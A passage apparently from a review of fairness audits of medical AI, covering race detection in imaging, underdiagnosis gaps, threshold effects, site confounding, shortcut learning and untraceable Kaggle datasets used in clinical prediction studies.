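Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 patients to test four models that predicted whether cancer would return after surgery. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the models fairer on several measures. Both studies show that leaving race out of a model doesn't guarantee equal performance, though neither settles whether a model should use it.

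### Recognising race from medical images

Most image classifiers receive only the image, and radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested that assumption in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), using nine collections of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White for chest X-rays, and Black or White for other images), then tested the networks on other patients from the same collection and, where possible, on patients from other hospitals.

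On chest X-rays, the network's AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 when it was trained and tested on the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when it was tested on patients from a different one. On chest CT, the AUC was 0.96 on the same collection and 0.87 to 0.90 on others. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

The team then tested whether the networks were relying on body size or on diseases that are more common in some groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only about 0.65. The networks also did well when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital, so differences in equipment are an unlikely explanation.

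Damaging the images didn't remove the information about race either. One filter left so little visible structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray, yet the network could still predict race. In most cases, a network could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so the mix of diseases may matter more than the other tests suggest.

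Gichoya and colleagues could not determine what the networks were detecting. They excluded Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. They also mention an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC for race and other attributes was much lower, at 0.66, and suggest that the earlier study's training method may explain the difference.

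They still concluded that it may be impossible to make a classifier "colorblind" by removing racial information from medical images. They recommended including self-reported race in imaging datasets where possible, so that auditors can check the results.

### Whether classifiers use what they could recognise

Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a new disparity in diagnosis. They trained their networks to predict race, whereas a diagnostic classifier is trained to predict disease and might not use any traces of race in the image.

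*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that disease classifiers encode substantial information about age, sex and race, even though they weren't trained to predict these attributes. The researchers took networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images, and retrained only the final step to predict a demographic attribute from what the frozen parts already encoded.

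A classifier can contain information about race without using it to diagnose. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a classifier uses such information. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but their experiments don't establish this. They rely on earlier audits that found gaps between racial groups, and those gaps could have other causes.

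### Chest X-ray audits in 2020 and 2021

One possible cause is the mix of patients in the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained classifiers for 14 diseases on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, which records each patient's sex. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. Every set had the same number of images, and the male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

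Classifiers trained only on men had a lower AUC for women, and those trained only on women had a lower AUC for men. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A classifier trained on equal numbers did about as well for women as one trained only on women, and likewise for men. The same pattern appeared in CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and with two other types of network.

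None of these classifiers received the patient's sex as an input, so the experiments refute the argument that leaving an attribute out prevents bias, at least when the training data is badly unbalanced. They don't show that a typical public dataset causes the same problem, because the full NIH collection is 56.5% male and CheXpert about 60%, much closer to balance than the training sets that caused it.

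In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues audited classifiers trained on the collections as they were. They used MIMIC (from a Boston hospital), CheXpert, NIH and a combination of the three with 707,626 images. The classifiers received only the images. Using one threshold for everyone, the researchers mainly measured the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the classifier labelled "no finding", a label that would make those patients wait longest in an emergency queue.

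In MIMIC, this error was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still among patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, were missed more often than White women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could compare racial groups only in MIMIC, because the other two collections then offered only sex and age. Even in MIMIC, about 100,000 X-rays had no race recorded, because the hospital had collected it only for patients admitted to intensive care.

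The NIH collection showed the opposite pattern for sex and age, with more missed disease among men and patients over 80. Few patients were over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, so the result may not apply to ordinary hospitals. Even so, a gap found in one collection may not exist in another.

The gaps in MIMIC also warrant caution. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The confidence intervals measure the variation between five training runs tested on the same patients, so they don't indicate how much the results might change with different patients.

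The results also depended on the measure. Among patients whom the classifiers labelled "no finding", the share who were ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. By that measure, the classifiers did better on women and younger patients, the groups with more missed disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common disease was.

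### Five X-ray collections, two with race

By 2025, auditors could get race labels for CheXpert as well. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which Yuzhe Yang and colleagues published in *Science Advances* that March, covers five collections.

| Collection | Location | Images | Attributes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | Sex, age, race |
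| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,458 | Sex, age, race |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | Sex, age |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | Sex, age |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | Sex, age |

Yang and colleagues mainly audited CheXzero, a model that learned by matching MIMIC X-rays to their written reports, without diagnostic labels. To test for pneumonia, a user gives the model two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and it calculates which better fits the X-ray. In theory, such a model might avoid some of the bias in human labels.

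On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero did as well as three radiologists or better overall, with an AUC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for two other conditions. But the model's rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' rates did. This was true for sex, age and race, and especially for Black women compared with White men.

The racial part of this comparison is weak because it probably includes few Black patients. If the 666 images have the same mix as the whole collection, only about 36 show Black patients, and perhaps 15 show Black women. The numbers for any one disease would be smaller. The reported P values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for so few patients. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, in which case they mostly reflect the number of resamples.

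MIMIC has far more Black patients, who account for 55,611 images. In that dataset, the model wrongly gave "no finding" more often to women, to Black patients and to patients aged 18 to 40, and even more often to Black women. Age made the largest difference. Among women, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

PadChest has labels for 174 findings, so Yang and colleagues could audit more than the usual dozen. They kept the 48 that appeared in more than 100 images and that the model could detect reasonably well. The sensitivity gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48, and was largest for multiple nodules, at 24 points. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

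The model detected every tracheostomy tube (a breathing tube in the neck) in one age group and none in the other, a gap of 100 points. Only 163 images showed such a tube, so one of the age groups may have had very few.

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero, which learns from reports, with a conventional classifier trained on diagnostic labels. The two had almost the same AUC for "no finding" on MIMIC. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups there, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections, so learning from reports gave no consistent advantage in fairness.

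Another experiment added the patient's group to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. Withholding a patient's group from a classifier can therefore leave a gap wider than necessary, though supplying it does not reliably help.

The audit has no results by race for NIH, PadChest and VinDr, which don't record it.

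### How a shared threshold creates a gap

These audits measured errors at a single decision threshold, so a gap in sensitivity between two groups can arise even if the classifier separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both. Suppose it scores ten patients in each group from 0 to 100 and counts a score of 50 or more as positive.

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
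|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 20, 25, 30, 40, 55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Group B | 30, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 5, 10, 15, 25, 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Each patient in group B scores 15 points lower than the matching patient in group A. Patients rank in the same order within each group, so the AUC is the same for both. But a threshold of 50 results in twice as many missed cases in group B as in group A, and no false positives in group B. Lowering the threshold to 35 for group B would give both groups the same sensitivity and specificity without retraining.

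Glocker and colleagues had already found one network whose ROC curves were similar across racial groups but whose error rates at a shared threshold were not. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern holds more generally. They took 13 public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each disease or finding. Of the resulting 133 classifiers, 117 were for chest X-rays. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, chosen to give a sensitivity of 0.80 on a separate set of images.

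The results for race in the two collections that record it were:

| | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant racial gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant racial gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Classifiers with a significant racial gap in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

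Real gaps in sensitivity may have gone undetected, because few X-rays show any given disease. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the median classifier detected 70% of findings in White patients but only 50% in Hispanic patients. It also raised fewer false alarms for the Hispanic patients (13 per 100 compared with 28), the same combination as for group B in the example.

In MIMIC, the racial group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, where this happened in 48 classifiers, compared with 39 expected by chance.

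Lotfinia and colleagues then trained 22 encoders to see whether different training data would help. They trained some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and others on reports with the words for race, sex and age deleted. The median racial gap in false positives stayed between 9 and 10 per 100 in both cases. It was also about 9 per 100 with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The gap therefore doesn't depend on an encoder having learned to recognise race, although even random features may carry some information about race.

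### What the threshold explanation changes

The threshold explanation fits the 2021 underdiagnosis study well. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, and concluded that the classifiers were selectively underdiagnosing those groups. That conclusion still holds, and missed disease harms patients just as much when a threshold is the cause. But the classifiers may have ranked patients in those groups just as well, in which case a hospital could reduce the gap by adjusting the threshold, without a new model.

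The choice of threshold doesn't explain the 2020 experiments. Larrazabal and colleagues measured AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and found that a classifier trained only on men was worse at telling sick women from healthy ones. Thresholds also don't explain the age gaps in AUC that Lotfinia and colleagues found within hospitals, which were significant for 64 of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers.

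The claim that racial groups don't differ in AUC is uncertain. In MIMIC, the median gap between the best and worst group was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant. Some of the 0.060 is chance, since the best and worst of several small groups will always differ a little, but a real gap of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

The evidence for gaps in error rates is stronger. Many patients have several X-rays, and treating each image as a separate person makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels so that any gap was due to chance, a test that counted images still produced a "significant" gap in false positives 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that counted patients. They then reanalysed published audits to account for this, and 16 of 21 gaps in error rates from chest X-ray studies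 remained significant.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues described the problems with separate thresholds before the new results. A hospital would need to know each patient's group. Each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and thresholds for small groups are unreliable. Equalizing missed disease alone is easy but could create large gaps in false alarms. If a classifier ranks patients less well in one group, equalizing both kinds of error may require deliberately making it worse for another. Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test separate thresholds.

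Either way, an auditor needs group labels to find out which problem a classifier has.

### When an audit finds little or nothing

Some audits find no clear gap. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested classifiers for skin cancer and for glaucoma, an eye disease. They found no significant difference by skin type, race or ethnicity on any measure. But the tests could typically detect only AUC gaps larger than 7 to 10 points, and just 689 of the skin images showed the two darkest skin types.

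They found no significant gap in AUC between men and women in four of the five chest X-ray collections they tested. In the fifth, PadChest, several classifiers were better at detecting an enlarged heart in women than in men. They also found no significant gap between the sexes in false positives in the NIH collection.

A gap can also shrink when an auditor compares similar patients. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by type of insurance for 59 of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers. But Medicare mainly covers older people, and when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, none of these gaps remained significant. An auditor without an age column might have attributed them to income or access to care.

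Other reports of no gap deserve less trust. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes a program that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The program flagged 83% of these events among White children and 57% among Black children. The paper reports no significant difference (P = 0.07) and states that the program "exhibited fairness". But the study included too few patients for this result to be evidence of fairness; the confidence interval for Black children ran from 33% to 81%.

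### Mammograms with and without race

Comparing two large mammography collections shows what auditors can do with and without race labels. EMBED, from Emory University in Atlanta, records race and has roughly equal numbers of images from Black and White patients. The other, from a 2022 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), has no race column. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) audited a classifier on each in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*.

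An audit on EMBED found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups. The share of positive results that were correct was slightly but significantly lower for Black patients, at just under 88%, compared with 90% overall. Prevalence doesn't explain the gap, because positive cases were more common among Black patients (3.8% of images, compared with 3.0% for White patients), which should have made their positive results more reliable.

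"Correct" here means the classifier agreed with a radiologist who rated the mammogram suspicious or worse. Not all of these patients had cancer, so the comparison also depends on the radiologists' judgement.

The race labels also made it possible to find lower sensitivity in groups defined by more than one attribute. Sensitivity was 68% overall, but 62% for Black patients with the least dense breasts and 51% for White patients aged 80 or over. Some groups had too few cases to draw useful conclusions. For example, EMBED has only 19 positive images from American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

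Kundu and colleagues tried a separate threshold for the oldest patients. It raised sensitivity by 4.7 points and lowered specificity by only 0.4, but sensitivity remained well below average.

The RSNA collection has 54,706 mammograms, 1,158 of them from breasts with cancer. Kundu and colleagues tested the competition's winning entry, which had an AUC of 0.92. They could compare patients by age, breast density and scanner but not by race.

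They could also compare the two sites that supplied the images. Sensitivity was 14 points higher at one site, although that site had contributed fewer training images. The patients at the two sites may have differed in race, but the RSNA data can't show whether they did, or whether that contributed to the gap. The small difference found in EMBED doesn't answer either question, because it comes from a different classifier, different hospitals and a different definition of a positive case.

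### A diabetes classifier tested on 1.3 million people

Diabetes audits can use larger datasets than the Pima file, which covers 768 women. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built a classifier on 15,685 adults from NHANES, a US survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests. They then tested it on 1,285,783 adults from BRFSS, a US telephone survey. The classifier uses eight facts that need no blood test, including age, sex, race, body mass index and smoking, to estimate whether a person has diabetes.

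The AUC fell from 0.794 on NHANES to 0.717 on BRFSS. A drop of this size is common in external validation, and much easier to believe than the nearly perfect scores Parvez and Mufti reported for their model on the Pima data. Part of the drop may come from differences in how the surveys identify diabetes. NHANES can detect it with a blood test, while BRFSS relies on people reporting a doctor's diagnosis, so it counts people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy.

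The audit found little difference by sex, with an AUC of 0.723 for men and 0.712 for women. Pall and colleagues report that this gap is not statistically significant (P = 0.142), but that P value doesn't fit their confidence intervals, which are narrow and don't overlap. With more than half a million people of each sex, even a one-point gap should be significant, though it is too small to matter much in practice.

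Age made a much larger difference. The AUC was 0.742 for people aged 18 to 39 but only 0.607 for those aged 60 or over, who are more likely to have diabetes. It was also lower for people with obesity (0.698) than for people of normal weight (0.735).

Pall and colleagues couldn't do a full audit by race because race was missing for 44.2% of the people in their BRFSS data (about 568,000). Race was still one of the classifier's eight inputs, and they say they filled blanks in such columns with the most common category. If they did this for race, the classifier treated hundreds of thousands of people of unknown race as members of the largest racial group.

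## Datasets whose origin is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know where a dataset's records came from can draw the wrong conclusions, even if the dataset gives every patient's race, sex and age. An apparent difference between racial groups may be a difference between hospitals, and a classifier that seems to detect a disease may have learned to recognise which scanner produced the image. If nobody can trace the records, they may not describe real patients.

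### When a hospital passes for a racial group

Suppose a classifier finds 95% of diseased patients at one hospital and 75% at another, perhaps because the second hospital has an older X-ray machine. Within each hospital, it does equally well for groups A and B, but most diseased patients at the first hospital belong to group A, and most at the second belong to group B.

| Diseased patients found | Group A | Group B |
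|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 19 of 20 (0.95) |
| Second hospital | 15 of 20 (0.75) | 60 of 80 (0.75) |
| Both hospitals | 91 of 100 (0.91) | 79 of 100 (0.79) |

An auditor without a site column sees only the bottom row, which shows a gap of 12 points. The whole gap comes from the hospitals. Of the diseased patients in group A, 80% went to the first hospital, compared with 20% in group B, and sensitivity was 20 points higher there:

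$$(0.80-0.20)\times(0.95-0.75)=0.12$$

An auditor who knows the site can compare the groups within each hospital, where the gap disappears.

The classifier still misses 21 patients in group B and only 9 in group A, so the harm to group B is real. But judging by the site column, retraining the classifier on more patients from group B might achieve little, while a better machine at the second hospital would help patients in both groups.

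Differences between hospitals can also hide a performance gap between groups. In the next example, the classifier does 10 points worse for group B at both hospitals, but most of group B's patients attend the hospital where it works better.

| Diseased patients found | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 19 of 20 (0.95) | 68 of 80 (0.85) |
| Second hospital | 64 of 80 (0.80) | 14 of 20 (0.70) |
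| Both hospitals | 83 of 100 (0.83) | 82 of 100 (0.82) |

Without the site column, an auditor would find a gap of one point and probably stop there.

Splitting patients by site makes the groups smaller. A result of 19 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.99, so an auditor with so few patients could suspect either pattern but not confirm it.

### Data source in a breast MRI audit

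*Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, October 2025), an audit using breast MRI scans, found signs of both problems. It used MAMA-MIA, a public dataset that combines four collections of scans from 1,506 women with breast cancer and records each woman's age, ethnicity and source collection. The audit tested a program that outlines tumours, not one that diagnoses them, but site can confound comparisons between groups for either kind of program.

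The team compared the program's outlines with those of 16 expert radiologists, using two measures. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart their edges are, and the team used a version that ignores the largest 5% of distances. For each measure, they counted the best quarter of outlines as high-quality and compared the share of high-quality outlines between groups.

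The gap in overlap between ethnic groups was 3 percentage points in the pooled data but 10 points within I-SPY2, one of the four collections. Edge distance was significantly worse for Asian women in the pooled data. Adjusting for the source of the scans reduced the ethnic effect on edge distance by 64%, so much of that effect came from differences between the collections. The same adjustment reduced the effect on overlap by only 6.2%.

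Parikh and colleagues interpret the overlap result as a bias intrinsic to the program, which is a strong reading because the pooled difference in overlap was not statistically significant (P = 0.17). Much of the 10-point gap in I-SPY2 could be chance, since only about 86 of the 1,506 women were Asian and about 51 belonged to the smallest ethnic category. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap.

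The findings on age were more robust. Women under 40 had high-quality outlines only 70% as often as women over 55, and the difference remained significant after the team adjusted for source. It shrank somewhat but persisted when they trained a new model on equal numbers of women from each age group. Without the source column, an auditor would have reached a roughly correct conclusion about age and a misleading one about ethnicity, without being able to tell which was misleading.

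Provenance includes the origin of the labels as well as the scans. MAMA-MIA has one set of outlines drawn by radiologists and another drawn by a program, and many datasets have only the second kind. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tested the same model against both sets in a companion paper, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. The gap in average Dice score between the youngest and oldest women was 0.040 against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056 against the program's, 40% larger. An auditor who doesn't know whether a person or a program produced the reference labels can't judge how much of a gap comes from the labels.

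### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

A classifier can also learn differences between sites instead of signs of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

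They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new patients.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone. In the combined test, it could raise its score by recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, reached an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital gives no advantage when all the test images come from one hospital.

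A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified all but 14 of 30,450 test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could identify an NIH X-ray without the token, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to do so with at least 95% certainty.

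Zech and colleagues showed that networks use an image's hospital of origin as a shortcut when it helps them predict pneumonia. They built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with the same overall share of pneumonia. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 in internal validation, on new patients from those hospitals, and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 in internal validation but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

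The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The difference in prevalence may also be partly an artefact of labelling, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The network could use the difference whether or not labelling caused it.

Even a site column may not be detailed enough. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

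A shortcut may or may not create a gap between groups. In the first pair of hospitals above, a program that flagged every patient at the first hospital and none at the second would have a sensitivity of 0.80 in group A and 0.20 in group B. If each group had been split evenly between the hospitals, its sensitivity would be 0.50 in both groups, and a subgroup audit would find no disparity even though the program can't detect the disease.

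External validation can expose such a program if the auditor knows that the test patients came from somewhere else. When the data can't be traced, a supposedly external test set may contain images from the hospital that supplied the training set.

### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. An earlier version for images appeared in *Data AUDIT* (2023). The team described G-AUDIT in March 2025, and Whitehead (2026) reported on it in July 2026 in *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias*.

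Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that an attribute is a likely shortcut only if it helps predict the diagnosis (which they call utility) and a classifier can infer it from the image or other input (detectability). For example, a hospital with many cancer patients isn't a usable shortcut if its images look exactly like those from other hospitals.

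Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis $Y$:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the diagnosis, a standard measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the entropy that remains once the attribute is known. The tool also corrects for agreement expected by chance.

To measure detectability, the tool trains a model to predict the attribute from the input and tests it on records not used in training. But the model might predict the attribute from signs of the disease. If cancer patients are older, for example, signs of cancer in an image are also clues to age. Where the disease affects the input, the tool therefore trains separate models for patients with and without the disease.

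The team tried this on the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the diagnosis.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes described the images rather than the patients. An image's dimensions are unrelated to cancer but can reveal which camera or clinic it came from. The networks could infer the original dimensions even after the team had cropped and resized every image to the same size. A public copy with standardised images could therefore still let a classifier use this shortcut, but lack the information an auditor needs to detect it.

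To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial one, such as a visible watermark, and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then reversed the match in the test images to mislead any classifier that relied on it. When the artificial shortcut was as informative about the diagnosis as image dimensions were in the skin images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, and a classifier trained on the real images may not rely on their dimensions that heavily.

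G-AUDIT requires a diagnosis for each record and a recorded value for every attribute the user chooses to check. For the skin images, the attributes were the seven in the table. For a collection of doctors' notes, they were the patient's race and sex and the clinical specialty.

This requirement limits what the tool can do for a dataset of unknown origin. Without a column for the hospital or scanner, the tool can't test either one directly, although image dimensions may serve as a rough substitute. If every image came from one clinic, the clinic's utility would be zero, because an attribute that never varies can't help predict anything. The clinic would look harmless even if the classifier later failed at every other clinic. The team also excluded skin images with any missing attribute, so the results may not hold for incomplete records.

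Some shortcuts depend on features that have no column in any dataset. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a cancer clinic whose images often included a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth, and a general skin clinic whose images often did not. A classifier could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. G-AUDIT could test for this only if someone had first recorded which images contained a ruler.

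The doctors' notes show why it helps to record more than demographics. In two of three versions of the task, which was to detect stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A classifier that relied on specialty could therefore perform differently by sex or race, and an auditor who didn't know the specialty might misread the cause.

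A high score on both measures warrants investigation but doesn't prove a flaw, because some attributes predict a disease for good medical reasons. The tool also can't establish whether the records describe real patients.

### Two Kaggle datasets on stroke and diabetes

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, was looking for data to test prediction models on when he found two popular tables on Kaggle with no explanation of where they came from. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, *BMC Medicine*, June 2026) examines both tables and traces their use in research.

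They first checked the documentation against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. Neither dataset met any of the nine, and nothing established when, where, why or how the data were collected.

Хусаинов (2026) writes in *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*, a Russian report on the study, that the uploader of the stroke table described its source as private and told users to treat it as teaching material, not to use it for research. The uploader of the diabetes table wrote that the records came from several healthcare providers but declined to name them. Хусаинов also reports that the stroke table doesn't distinguish strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding, and that the diabetes table doesn't separate type 1 from type 2.

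The values themselves also looked suspicious.

| | Stroke table | Diabetes table |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,110 records, 12 columns | Exactly 100,000 records, 9 columns |
| Missing or repeated data | Only 0.3% of values missing, almost all of them body mass index | 6,939 fully duplicated rows |
| Unusual values | Ages stop at 82; the distribution of glucose changes abruptly after a certain group of ID numbers | Almost 30,000 people have a body mass index between 27 and 28 |

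None of these signs proves fabrication. Someone might have capped the ages to protect privacy, although the American HIPAA checklist requires hiding exact ages only above 89. Filling in blanks with an average value could have produced the cluster of body mass indices. Two people can also have identical entries in a table with few columns. If the dataset's origin were known, an auditor could ask the hospital which explanation is right.

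The scoring program FanFAIR gives a dataset a higher score for having few missing values. Gibson and his colleagues instead counted the low share of missing values as a warning sign, because in real hospitals doctors skip tests and staff lose results. This is weak evidence on its own, since the Wisconsin Diagnostic file has no missing values and its origin is well documented.

The abstract of the researchers' preprint called both datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated", as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). The abstract of the published article says only that the researchers could not verify the data's authenticity. This weaker claim is enough to rule out using the datasets for medical research, because anyone who draws conclusions about patients must be able to show that the patients exist.

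### How the two tables reached clinics and reviews

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had used the stroke or diabetes tables for clinical prediction models. According to Хусаинов, 103 used the stroke table, 20 used the diabetes table, one used both, and the remaining one was a stroke study that a journal had already retracted. Together, the studies reported only about 7% of the information on data origin listed in the checklist.

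The diabetes table also closely resembles the Kaggle dataset that Parvez and Mufti used to train models they later tested on the Pima data. Both have 100,000 rows and include HbA1c, so they are probably the same file. If they are, the models were trained on records that may not describe real people, then externally validated on a well-documented group of women.

Several studies named a source for the stroke data, but the sources conflict. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, health records from the consultancy McKinsey, and organisations including the World Health Organization. Someone who read only one of these studies would have had no obvious reason to doubt the source it named.

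The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles went beyond comparing algorithms and made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. Researchers had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still available to the public.

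The evidence of clinical use seems to come from the articles themselves. Retraction Watch describes one that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that reported a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third that said its model was being deployed at a local heart clinic. It isn't known how many patients the models affected, or whether they harmed anyone.

Eighty-six review articles cite the models from these studies. Adrian Barnett, a statistician who worked on the study, told Retraction Watch that this has "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, included ten articles that used Kaggle data, compared with three that used electronic health records.

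Researchers then cited the stroke dataset's popularity to defend using it. When the Australian team questioned one of the stroke papers online, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors couldn't document where the data came from or whether they were accurate. In July, researchers justified using the stroke table in another preprint by noting that more than 100 articles had done so. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, that figure came from the Australian team's work, which had presented it as a warning.

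### Kaggle's reply, retractions and removals

Kaggle, which Google owns, told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where data come from. A spokesperson said that the two datasets didn't break Kaggle's rules and that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking and development, but "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". When Gibson complained to Kaggle, a representative said that the company was working on ways to label synthetic data more clearly, and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

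Kaggle is right that synthetic data have proper uses, but its reply doesn't fit the diabetes table well. The uploader presented the records as coming from real healthcare providers, and users can't follow a rule about synthetic data unless someone tells them the data are synthetic.

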